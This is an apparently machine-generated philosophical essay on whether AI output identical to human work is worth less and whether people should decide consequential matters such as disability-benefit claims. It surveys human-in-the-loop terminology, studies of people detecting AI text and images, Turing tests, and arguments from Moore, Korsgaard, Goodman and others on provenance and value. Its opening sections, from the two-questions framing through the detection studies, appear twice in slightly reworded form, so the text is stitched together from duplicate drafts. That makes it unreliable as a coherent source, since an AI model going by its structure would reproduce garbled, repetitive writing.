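# Why human involvement in AI decisions matters, and whether human work differs from AI output that looks the same

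## The two questions and the terms they need

AI systems now draft letters, assess benefit claims, read medical scans and rank job applicants, and the result often looks just like what a person would have produced. This has led to debate over two questions. The first, about value, is whether something a person made can be worth more than something an AI system made when nobody can tell them apart. The second, about decisions, is whether a person should make, check or answer for a decision that seriously affects somebody's life, even if an AI system would decide the same way. In everyday conversation, people combine these questions into a general feeling that a human ought to be involved somewhere, and it takes an example or two to separate them.

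Imagine two identically worded letters refusing a woman's claim for a disability benefit because her medical evidence does not show that she needs help with enough daily activities. A caseworker at the benefits office wrote one, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, produced the other. Now imagine two identically worded letters of condolence to a man whose father has died. An old colleague of the father wrote one, and a language model produced the other after someone typed a one-line request.

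The condolence letters raise the question about value almost on its own. They involve no decision, so nobody gains or loses money and there is nothing to appeal. The two letters differ only in where they came from, so if the son would rather have the colleague's letter, and is right to, that difference must be the reason.

The refusal is different, because the woman may care about who judged her claim and not about the prose at all. The caseworker might study the file, decide to refuse, and have a language model write the letter, or the system might decide and the caseworker type up the result. An argument about the refusal therefore needs to be clear about whether it concerns who wrote the letter or who made the decision. Someone can consistently find a machine-made condolence letter worthless and be happy for a machine to assess benefit claims, perhaps because it would be quicker and less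 affected by mood, or hold the reverse.

### How the letters come about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, producing the letter one token at a time. The starting text for the refusal would contain the claim form, the medical reports and the benefit rules, while the starting text for the condolence letter would be the one-line request. Many recent models also generate a long stretch of working text before the answer. Because of the randomness, a second run on the same file can give different wording, and occasionally a different decision.

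The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. In training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting text from an enormous collection, then adjust them further so that its answers score better with human raters or automated graders. Nobody writes down a rule for refusing disability claims. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two ways such systems are opaque. They are opaque in practice because they have too many weights and connections for a person to go through, and developers may replace a model before anyone could finish. They are often opaque in principle too, because training fixes part of the program without anyone knowing which parts reflect human instructions and which reflect patterns in the data.

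Image generators commonly work differently, starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. The philosopher Julia Minarik explains this method in *Synthetic Disenchantment*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

The caseworker opens the file, reads the claim form and the doctor's report, and compares them with the rules, activity by activity. If something doesn't fit, she might phone the claimant or ask a colleague. She remembers similar claims. She may be tired, or behind on her targets. Once she has decided to refuse the claim, she probably takes most of the wording from standard paragraphs. The father's colleague has no rules to apply. He remembers the man, tries a sentence, crosses it out and tries another.

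In each pair, the product is the same but the process differs. The "product" is the output itself (the text, image or decision), and the "process" is how it came about. An output's "provenance" is its history, meaning who or what made it and how. Provenance can matter even when no inspection of the output would reveal it. Minarik gives the example of a dollar bill, which has legal value if it comes from the mint but none if it is a counterfeiter's perfect copy. It is much harder to say whether provenance matters in the same way for letters.

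It helps to ask what sort of value is at stake. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. A condolence letter comforts the son, and that is instrumental. If comfort were all there was to it, the machine's letter would be worth as much as the colleague's for as long as the son never found out. Somebody who thinks that the colleague's letter is worth more anyway, secret or no secret, is probably crediting it with final value, as the act of a person who knew the father and sat down to write. (People do tend to change their ratings of the same item when they hear that AI made it. This is the label effect, and it is a fact about raters, which leaves open whether the raters are right.)

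A consequential decision is one that seriously affects a person's liberty, health, income, work or legal position, such as the refusal of the benefit. The choice of whether to open a condolence letter with "Dear David" does not meet this definition.

### Where a person can stand

Suppose that the benefits office does use an AI system. There are still several places for people in the arrangement.

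Some people choose the rules and the data, test the system on old claims, and decide how strong the evidence must be before the system is deployed, then let it run. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person acts on it. For example, a draft refusal waits until a caseworker approves or changes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Refusals go out without prior approval, but a supervisor with a dashboard can stop them. A person may also become involved only on appeal, when a claimant objects to a refusal she has already received. A reviewer is anyone who checks the system's output and has the power to accept or change it. An override is a reviewer's replacement of that output with a different decision.

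These are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, no letter goes out; with a person on the loop, the letter goes out anyway; and with a person hearing appeals, the decision stands. The test hardly applies to people involved before deployment, because their work on the system is over by the time the woman files her claim.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize this vocabulary in *Humanwashing*. They trace the loop back to the remote control of machines, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A benefits decision has no such return path. Being "in the loop" can also mean either having control or being informed, since a friend who keeps you in the loop expects you to know things but usually not to act on them. The phrase can also blur the difference between training a model and deciding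 a case. People who rate a model's sample letters during training shape the model, but they never see this woman's claim. Wilson and colleagues think the vagueness suits vendors, who can advertise a human in the loop without disclosing what the human does.

That seems a good reason to use the terms narrowly, for who has to act and when, and to let them carry no promise about quality. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on four hundred refusals a day without reading them is in the loop. She is also rubber-stamping, which is to say approving without real examination. Wood and Rebera make a similar point about both positions: the person may not understand the system well enough to intervene, or may simply be too slow, as anybody would be in high-frequency trading. (What the law counts as human involvement is a further matter again.)

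### Two ways of being the same

"The AI's answer looks the same as the human's" can mean that a single output matches, as when the AI writes the same refusal that the caseworker would have written. It can also mean that the deciders match, so that the AI and the caseworker would make the same decision on every claim.

Here h(x) is the caseworker's decision on claim x, and m(x) is the system's. The two identical letters show that h(x) = m(x) for one claim. The system is a matching decider only if h(x) = m(x) for every claim, including those nobody has filed yet. A program that refuses every claim agrees with the caseworker whenever she refuses one, but it is not a matching decider if she approves any.

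No one can observe a matching decider directly, either. Suppose the office draws 300 old claims at random and the system agrees with the caseworkers on all of them. The true rate of disagreement could still be around 1%, because the usual 95% upper bound after zero disagreements in n cases is roughly 3/n. At 100,000 claims a year, up to 1,000 people would get a different answer. The bound applies to next year's claims only if they resemble last year's, which they wouldn't after a new illness or a change in the rules. Caseworkers also disagree with each other, so someone has to decide which caseworker the system should match.

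The question about value needs only the first kind of sameness, because it is about two particular things. For decisions, it matters which kind is meant. A claimant who objects that the system will get other people's claims wrong is denying that it matches a good caseworker, and better evidence might change her mind. If she would object even to a system that agreed with a good caseworker on every possible claim, her objection is not about accuracy and needs a different sort of argument.

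### Whether people can tell

If a human text and an AI text match word for word, nobody can tell them apart by reading them. In practice the two are similar but not identical, and researchers have tested how well people can tell which is which. In most of these tests, random guessing would be right about half the time.

For text, results have been close to chance for years. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work on self-presentations and poetry. Over six experiments, 4,600 people correctly identified 50 to 52% of AI-written self-presentations, and readers of poetry were right 46.6% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could beat chance; in six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could. Some of the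 material was similar to the letters. Seventeen readers of medical school applications correctly identified the authorship of 56% of personal statements. In another study, 45 licensed clinicians could not tell AI-written replies to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from experts' replies.

The review probably slightly understates how well people can tell AI output from human work. Ramos found only 2 of 24 text results clearly above 50%, but calculated the margin of error from the number of raters, ignoring how many items each judged. So two raters who identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy do not count as clearly better than chance. The search also covered a single database, and Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 hits. One small result in the review seems important because a son opening a condolence letter gets no warning that AI may have written it.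 In a study of 21 women, participants who knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, against 52% for those without the warning.

Some readers are very good at telling AI-written articles from human ones. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article, though they had no training or feedback. On a shared batch of 60, four readers who did not use the models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, yet they were confident. The good readers relied on words common in AI writing, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.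 Still, one of the five caught only 17% of the articles from o1-pro, the newest model tested, and all the models date from 2024. Refusal letters are also formulaic whoever writes them, so I expect them to give such readers fewer clues than magazine articles do.

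## The two questions and the terms they need

AI systems now draft letters, assess benefit claims, read medical scans and rank job applicants, and the result often looks just like what a person would have produced. This has led to two debates. The first, about value, is whether something a person made can be worth more than something an AI system made when nobody can tell the two apart. The second, about decisions, is whether a person should make, check or answer for a decision that seriously affects somebody's life, even where an AI system would decide the same way. In everyday talk, people express both as a general feeling that a human ought to be involved somewhere, and it takes an example or two to distinguish them.

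Imagine two identically worded letters refusing a woman's claim for a disability benefit, on the ground that her medical evidence does not show that she needs help with enough daily activities. A caseworker at the benefits office wrote one, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, produced the other. Now imagine a second pair, also identically worded, offering condolences to a man whose father has died. An old colleague of the father wrote one, and a language model produced the other from someone's one-line request.

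The condolence letters isolate the question about value fairly well, because they involve no decision to appeal and no money to gain or lose. The two letters differ only in where they came from, so if the son prefers the colleague's letter, and is right to, that difference must be the reason.

In the case of the refusal, the woman may not care about the prose at all, but she may care who judged her claim. Whether a human wrote the letter and whether a human made the decision are separate questions, and anyone arguing about the refusal needs to be clear about which they mean. The caseworker might study the file, decide to refuse, and have a language model write the letter, or the system might decide and the caseworker type up the result. Someone could also consistently find a machine-made condolence letter worthless and be happy for a machine to assess benefit claims, since it might be quicker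 and less affected by mood, or hold the opposite views.

### How the letters come about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, building the letter one token at a time. The starting text would contain the claim form, medical reports and benefit rules for the refusal, and the one-line request for the condolence letter. Many recent models also generate a long stretch of working text before the answer. Because of the randomness, a second run on the same file can give different wording, and occasionally a different decision.

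The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. In training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts text from an enormous collection well, then adjust them further so that its answers score better with human raters or automated graders. Nobody writes down a rule for refusing disability claims. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two ways such systems are opaque. The systems are opaque in practice because they have too many weights and connections for a person to go through, and developers may replace a model before anyone could finish. They are often opaque in principle too, because training fixes part of the program, and people may not know which parts reflect human instructions and which are patterns in the data.

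Image generators commonly use another method. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt, as the philosopher Julia Minarik explains in *Synthetic Disenchantment* on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

The caseworker opens the file, reads the claim form and the doctor's report, and compares them with the rules, activity by activity. If something doesn't fit, she might phone the claimant or ask a colleague. She remembers similar claims. She may also be tired, or behind on her targets. She decides to refuse the claim, then probably picks most of the wording from standard paragraphs. The father's colleague has no rules to apply. He remembers the man, tries a sentence, crosses it out and tries another.

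In each pair, the product (the text, image or decision itself) is the same, but the process (how it came about) differs. An output's provenance is its history, including who or what made it and how. Provenance can matter even when no inspection would reveal it. Minarik gives the example of money. Legally, a dollar bill from the mint has value, while a good copy from a crook's basement has none. It is much harder to say whether letters are like money in this respect.

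It helps to ask what sort of value is at stake. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. A condolence letter comforts the son, and that is instrumental. If comfort were all there was to it, the machine's letter would be worth as much as the colleague's for as long as the son never found out. Somebody who thinks that the colleague's letter is worth more anyway, secret or no secret, is probably crediting it with final value, as the act of a person who knew the father and sat down to write. (People do tend to change their ratings of the same item when they hear that AI made it. This is the label effect, and it is a fact about raters, which leaves open whether the raters are right.)

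A consequential decision is one that seriously affects a person's liberty, health, income, work or legal position, such as the refusal of the benefit. Deciding whether to open a condolence letter with "Dear David" is not consequential in this sense.

### Where a person can stand

Suppose that the benefits office does use an AI system. There are still several places for people in the arrangement.

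Some people do their work before deployment. They choose the rules and the data, test the system on old claims, and decide how strong the evidence must be. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person acts on it. For example, a draft refusal stays on the caseworker's screen until she approves or changes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Refusals go out, but a supervisor with a dashboard can stop them. In other cases, a person comes in only on appeal, when a claimant objects to a refusal she has already received. A reviewer is anyone who checks the system's output and has the power to accept or change it. When a reviewer replaces the output with a different decision, that is an override.

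These are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. No letter goes out if the person is in the loop, but it does if they are on the loop. On appeal, the decision stands. The question hardly arises for involvement before deployment, because the person's work on the system is over by the time the woman files her claim.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the term "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. They trace the loop to the remote control of machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors. A benefits decision has no such return path. The term can also mean either having control or being informed, since a friend who keeps you "in the loop" expects you to know things but usually not to act on them. And it can obscure the difference between training a model and deciding a case. People who rate a model's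 sample letters during training shape the model, but they never see this woman's claim. Wilson and colleagues think the vagueness suits vendors, who can advertise a human in the loop without disclosing what the human does.

That seems a good reason to use the terms narrowly, for who has to act and when, and to let them carry no promise about quality. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on four hundred refusals a day without reading them is in the loop. She is also rubber-stamping, which is to say approving without real examination. Wood and Rebera make a similar point about both positions: the person may not understand the system well enough to intervene, or may simply be too slow, as anybody would be in high-frequency trading. (What the law counts as human involvement is a further matter again.)

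### Two ways of being the same

"The AI's answer looks the same as the human's" can mean that one output matches, as when the system's refusal of a claim is the same as the one the caseworker would have written. It can also mean that the deciders match, so that the system and the caseworker would give the same decision on every claim.

Let h(x) be the caseworker's decision on claim x, and m(x) the system's. The two identical letters show that h(x) = m(x) for one claim. The system is a matching decider only if this holds for every claim, including those nobody has filed yet. For example, a program that refuses every claim matches the caseworker on all the claims she refuses, but not on any she approves.

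No one can observe a matching decider directly, either. If the office draws 300 old claims at random and the system agrees with the caseworkers on all of them, the true rate of disagreement could still be around 1%, since the usual 95% upper bound after zero disagreements in n cases is roughly 3/n. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, that rate would give up to 1,000 people a different answer. The bound also assumes that next year's claims resemble last year's, which would no longer hold after a new illness or a change in the rules. Caseworkers also disagree with each other, so someone has to choose which caseworker the system should match.

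The question about value needs only the first kind of sameness, because it is about two particular things. For decisions, it matters which kind people have in mind. A claimant who objects that the system will get other people's claims wrong is denying that it matches a good caseworker, and better evidence might change her mind. If she would object even to a system that agreed with a good caseworker on every possible claim, her complaint is not about accuracy and needs a different sort of argument.

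### Whether people can tell

If a person and an AI produce word-for-word identical text, no one can tell from the text which of them wrote it. In practice their outputs are only similar, and researchers have tested how well people can tell them apart. In most of these tests, random guessing would be right about half the time.

Average readers have stayed close to chance at identifying AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work on AI-generated self-presentations, in which 4,600 people across six experiments were right about 50 to 52% of the time, and on poetry, where readers were right 46.6% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. The researchers doubted that people could beat chance in 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants, and concluded that people could in six, with 916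 participants. Some of the material tested is similar to the letters. Seventeen readers of medical school applications identified the authorship of personal statements with 56% accuracy, and 45 licensed clinicians could not distinguish AI-written replies to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from experts' replies.

The review probably slightly understates how well people can tell AI output from human work. Ramos found only 2 of 24 text results clearly above 50%, but calculated the margin of error from the number of raters alone, ignoring how many items each one judged. So two raters who identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy do not count as clearly better than chance. The search also covered a single database, and Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 hits. In one small study in the review, of 21 women, participants who knew beforehand that their conversation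 partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, against 52% for those without the warning. This result seems important because a son opening a condolence letter has had no such warning.

Some readers are very good at telling AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-written. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article, though they had no training or feedback. Four other readers, who did not use the models for writing, judged a batch of 60 articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. The good readers relied on words that AI models use often, formulaic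 structure and vaguely optimistic endings. However, one of the five caught only 17% of the articles from o1-pro, the newest model in the test, and all the models date from 2024. A refusal letter is formulaic whoever writes it, so such readers would probably find fewer clues in one than in a magazine article.

People's accuracy at telling AI images from real ones ranges from about 54% to 85% across studies. Part of the spread comes from the choice of images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 deliberately difficult images, and its 165 participants averaged 54%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) mixed easy and hard images, and about 12,500 people got 62% of 287,000 judgements right. But selection cannot explain all of the spread. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated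 Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) also kept only the most convincing AI images, yet its 37,568 participants recognised 76% of them and 74% of the photographs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the highest figure, an average of 85.2% among 1,664 participants in a portrait test that used generators from July 2025.

How well people detect AI-generated images also depends heavily on the generator. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay people the kind of photographs that appear in civil disputes, such as damaged goods and dented cars. Accuracy was 64.8% overall but no better than chance on the two strongest generators (48.5% and 51.0%). Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that those from newer generators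 were not necessarily harder to spot. Training helped, and the 342 participants who returned five months later showed no significant decline.

All of these people judged finished items. In a Turing test the judge can ask questions, so it comes a little closer to testing the decider rather than a single output. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once and then pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish-language test from May 2026 that 36 people completed. According to the paper's title, a language model passed that test too. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) tested an earlier model with no time limit, and only one participant mistook it for the human.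 Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, so five-minute tests may overstate how well the machines pass as human.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that, among the 284 participants in Jones and Bergen's study, those who used chatbots more often were not consistently better at picking the human. This is somewhat at odds with Russell and colleagues' results for expert readers, unless the experience that helps is writing with the models rather than chatting with them. In any case, the woman with the refusal letter cannot question whoever or whatever wrote it and has only one page to go on.

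## Philosophical arguments on whether identical works can differ in value

If the son is right to prefer the colleague's letter, then two letters with the same words can differ in value. Moore's theory of intrinsic value seems to rule this out. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) called a kind of value intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and to what degree, depends solely on the thing's own nature. A thing therefore keeps its intrinsic value whatever happens around it, and anything exactly like it has that value to the same degree.

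Moore explained the idea with a kind of value that does not meet the definition. If "better" meant only "favoured by evolution", it would be a matter of fact which of two types of human being was better. But the answer would depend on the surroundings as well as on the people, because the losing type might have won under other circumstances.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) links this definition to Moore's earlier test of imagining a thing existing all by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. It is hard to see what would be good about either condolence letter if it were the only thing in the universe, with no colleague, father or son.

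Moore's theory therefore implies that the two works have equal intrinsic value, in his sense of the term. But the son's preference was supposed to rest on final value, which philosophers traditionally took to be the same as intrinsic value.

### Pens, dresses and hats

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard separated the question of whether people value something as an end or as a means from the question of whether it has its value in itself or gets it from outside. A thing could therefore get its value from outside and still be worth having for its own sake. One of her examples is a mink coat, whose value depends on cold weather, economics and what mink symbolises. That value is hardly intrinsic, yet people who want a mink coat would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer.

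Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is no longer useful, but Kagan suggested that the world would still be worse without it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, added a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, Napoleon's hat, a gun from the battle of Verdun, and an original painting compared with a copy. They also borrowed the example of a wilderness untouched by humans. In each case the value comes from how the thing relates to something else.

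One objection is that Diana's dress is valuable only as a means, because it gives an admirer an indirect connection to her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answered that people still value a wilderness they could never visit, so its usefulness for making contact with something can't fully explain why they value it.

A cleverer reply moves the value somewhere else. Perhaps the good thing is not the dress but the fact that a dress of Diana's exists. The relation to Diana is then an internal part of that fact, and Moore's theory survives. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought that this got the order wrong, since if it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubted that admirers of the dress believe that it makes the world a better place. The admirers may think only that somebody should look after it. (Kagan did say something of the kind about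 the pen, so the friends of these examples don't entirely agree.)

Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that the objects in these examples don't have final value. On the usual accounts, a thing with final value does not get that value from the value of something else. But if Diana had been a villain, her dress would not have the same value, so its value depends on the value of her life and can't be final. A defender might answer that it depends only partly on her life. Tucker thinks this reply would count far too many things as finally valuable. A knife's usefulness depends partly on its own shape, and nobody concludes from this that a useful knife is valuable for its own sake. He would call the value of the objects in the original examples sentimental.

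By the same reasoning, if the letter is precious because the colleague's thinking about the father was good, Tucker should call its value sentimental too. This weakens the son's position less than it seems to, because sentimental value isn't usefulness, and the two letters still differ in sentimental value. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a philosophy blog post, describes mementos in a way both sides might accept. People value a memento because it connects them to someone, and they value that connection in its own right. It is a further question whether the memento itself is what finally matters or only contributes to something larger.

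None of this shows that human authorship is the sort of history that matters. A letter's history also includes the shop that sold the paper, but nobody cares which shop it was. Michael Zimmerman raised a similar worry about rare stamps, asking why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when helping people to communicate does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen called this fair and said that only a theory of which things are in fact valuable could answer it.

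### Red squares, forgeries and rebuilt dunes

Philosophers of art have long argued about which histories matter. Danto, in *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace*, began with a plain square of primed canvas and a tan box, which a gallery might now exhibit as a painting and a sculpture. In a later book of the same title, he imagined a set of red squares that look exactly alike. One is a history painting of the Red Sea after it closed over Pharaoh's army (the joke is Kierkegaard's), another is a psychological portrait, and others are a still life, a landscape and a minimalist abstraction. The squares differ in what they are about, and so in what a critic could sensibly say of them. This is a strong argument that there is more to a work than its appearance, but it doesn't show that any of the squares is better than another.

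The literature on forgery addresses value more directly. In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman imagined a Rembrandt beside a copy that looked the same to him. He argued that knowing which is which matters to him even now, because he may later learn to see a difference and the knowledge guides his looking. The case of the forger Han van Meegeren supports this argument. In 1937 a leading expert hailed van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer, but people who know both painters' work can now tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer fairly easily.

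Goodman's argument doesn't apply to two letters that match word for word, because there is no difference between them that a reader could learn to see. He held that nobody can forge a poem by copying it, because any copy with the right letters in the right order is a genuine copy of the poem. But someone can forge a manuscript by pretending that a particular person wrote it out. A condolence letter seems more like the manuscript, because the son who receives it cares who it is from.

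Alfred Lessing, in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), argued that the fault in a forgery is not aesthetic. In his view, van Meegeren's fake Vermeer is as beautiful as it was before it was exposed, but it lacks originality, because Vermeer worked out that way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren repeated it in the twentieth. Denis Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), thought that beauty and achievement are harder to separate. He held that every work of art is a kind of performance, and that appreciating it includes appreciating what the artist achieved. A listener who marvels at the speed of a piano recording has good reason to withdraw some of the praise on learning that an engineer sped up the tape.

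In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot applied the argument to promises to restore a landscape after mining. He argued that even if the company put back every dune and plant, the result would be worth less than the original, as a fake is, because people value a wild place partly for having come about naturally. In *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, Green (1996) applied Korsgaard's distinctions to the environment. They are useful there because being untouched depends on a place's relation to people, so it can't give the place intrinsic value in Moore's sense. Matthes, in *Engaging with the Past*, examines the common assumption that whatever people value for its history is irreplaceable. If that assumption is wrong, the son could treasure the colleague's letter for its history and still accept a letter from another old friend in its place.

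In Elliot's dune example, human work lowers the value, so showing that origins matter is not enough to show that human origins are better. A defender of human letters and pictures therefore has to say what human work adds to them in particular.

### An AI wing for the gallery

In *Synthetic Disenchantment*, on the Blog of the APA, Julia Minarik imagines adding a modern wing to Danto's gallery, with two red canvases that look the same. The curator then reveals that a person made one (RedH) and an image generator made the other (RedAI). Minarik thinks it reasonable to value RedAI less because it is less creative, although she allows that machines may be creative to some degree.

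Her argument starts from the idea that calling a work creative partly describes how its maker produced it. The maker has to choose a direction because some insight suggests it is worth trying, rather than follow instructions or act at random. Viewers rarely see this happen, so they infer it from the finished work, which would explain why someone who can't play chess can't tell whether a move is brilliant. When they learn that an image generator made the picture, that inference no longer holds.

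This shows only that the process was different. To argue that the machine's work has less value, Minarik adds that people can learn from each other's choices. She knows what it is like to take a Polaroid, but she can't use a method of removing noise from random pixels. She also describes making things as a shared project of finding out what is worth caring about, and says that a machine without pleasure or passion can't contribute to it in the same way. The point about learning seems weak. Minarik admits that it may show only that people lack access to the value of the machine's work, and most gallery visitors couldn't use a sculptor's method of carving marble either. The argument from a shared project is more promising, but it is open to the charge of favouritism.

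*What AI "art" can teach us about art* (Chiodo, 2024) compares Edgar Allan Poe's poem *The Raven* with *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. The art collective Obvious produced the portrait using two neural networks and 15,000 paintings from the fourteenth to the nineteenth centuries. Poe claimed to have planned his poem like a mathematical problem, down to the long "o" in "nevermore", and he could explain why he chose melancholy. The only explanation for the portrait's dark colours and soft edges is that statistical correlations produced them. Chiodo concludes that art needs a maker who has lived a human life, reflected on it and given it a shape that other people can reflect on.

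She argues in part that the portrait is random, citing the Greek roots of the word "automation". This is unconvincing because an image that depends on 15,000 paintings is not haphazard. A current language model will also readily give a reason for choosing a sad tone, though the reason may not describe what happened inside it. Her appeal to lived experience is the better argument, and it doesn't depend on the portrait being random.

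Von Csefalvay (2023), in *The Lyre of Hephaestus*, goes further than either. He thinks that art is the process itself, so a machine can produce better drawings than his without producing art. He compares this to homicide, where the same death may be murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on the killer's state of mind. But the state of mind changes how we judge the killer, while the death stays the same. If art is like that, the process determines how much credit the maker deserves, and it remains unclear why the picture should be worth more.

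### What a condolence letter expresses

A condolence letter is the best case for closing this gap, because what the son receives is largely the act of writing to him. The argument goes like this:

1. A condolence letter expresses regard for the dead person and sympathy for the bereaved.
2. Words express regard only if somebody has that regard and means the words to convey it.
3. The colleague remembered the father and wrote in order to say so. Nobody did this when the model produced its letter from a one-line request.
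4. The son cares, reasonably and for its own sake, that somebody gave his father some thought.
5. So the colleague's letter contains something worth having that the other lacks, although the words are the same.

Von Csefalvay supports something like the second step with the example of a neighbour who calls out "how're you doing?" The neighbour may be curious or merely friendly, but he intends something beyond producing the words. Von Csefalvay also claims, with little argument, that no machine can have intentions. The argument about the letter doesn't need this claim, because even a machine with intentions would never have met the father.

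The third step most often fails in practice. The person who typed the one-line request may have been grieving and bad with words, and may have sent the draft only because it said what she felt. She would then have used the model much as people use a printed sympathy card, and people don't consider a signed card worthless. The colleague might have copied his phrases from an etiquette book while thinking about something else. So the argument is a reason to value letters that have real thought about the father behind them, and to value human wording only as evidence of that thought.

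### Achievement

A second argument draws on Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), which analyses an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some product, and traces much of an achievement's value to that difficulty. Achievements are valuable for their own sake. Two products can be identical even though one person struggled skilfully to make hers and another pressed a button. The history of the first product therefore includes something valuable for its own sake that the history of the second lacks.

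In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation can create achievement gaps in the workplace, where something good comes about but no person deserves much credit because a machine did the difficult part. These are the reverse of the responsibility gaps that writers on AI already worry about, which are harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed because no person knew enough or had enough control. Danaher and Nyholm fear that achievement gaps make work less meaningful for the people who still do it.

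That is a good reason to want people to keep doing difficult things, but a weaker reason to value what they produce. The achievement is part of the runner's life and does not make the town hall any better. Dutton would reply that in art the performance is part of the work. That may be right for a piano recital, but it is much less plausible for practical work such as a tax return.

Judging value by difficulty also gives odd results for letters. A fluent writer might need five minutes for a perfect condolence letter, and the son has no reason to prefer one that took an afternoon, unless the extra time shows how much the writer cared. In that case, he values the care the letter expresses rather than its difficulty. Van Meegeren worked very hard on his forgeries, and so did the engineers who built the language model, but their work had nothing to do with the son's father.

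### The case for judging only the work

Archaeologists can often see that a carving is magnificent without knowing who made it. An essay on The Creativity Post builds on this, arguing that if the maker determined whether something was art, people could not judge most ancient finds. Because those finds are at least known to be human-made, the essay also considers works found on another planet, and then two paintings with identical brush strokes, one by a person and one by an AI. A judge is told that painting A is the human's and gives a verdict, then is told that painting B is and gives another. If the verdict flips each time, the judge is not responding to anything in the paintings.

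Several people who work on AI art agree. Chiodo quotes the artist Leonel Moura, who says it no longer matters whether a work came directly from an artist or from some other process. She also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden's version of the Turing test, which a program passes if people can't tell its art from a human's, or if they see as much aesthetic value in it.

This position draws on the idea of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a drug's effectiveness doesn't depend on who discovered it. By the same reasoning, a picture's value shouldn't depend on who made it.

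The objection becomes more uncomfortable with a change of example. A critic admires an anonymous novel, learns that a woman wrote it, and marks it down. That is obviously prejudice. If another critic marks a novel down on learning that an AI system wrote it, and can say only that the author isn't one of us, the excuse sounds familiar. (The charge is that the preference is wrong, however common it may be.)

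There is also no clear class of purely human works to prefer. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* divides traditional picture-making into vision, planning and execution. Someone who uses an image generator hands over the execution and does a very different kind of planning. But Leonardo had apprentices, and may have painted little of the *Mona Lisa* himself. Critics once doubted that photography was art for much the same reason, but hardly anyone doubts it now.

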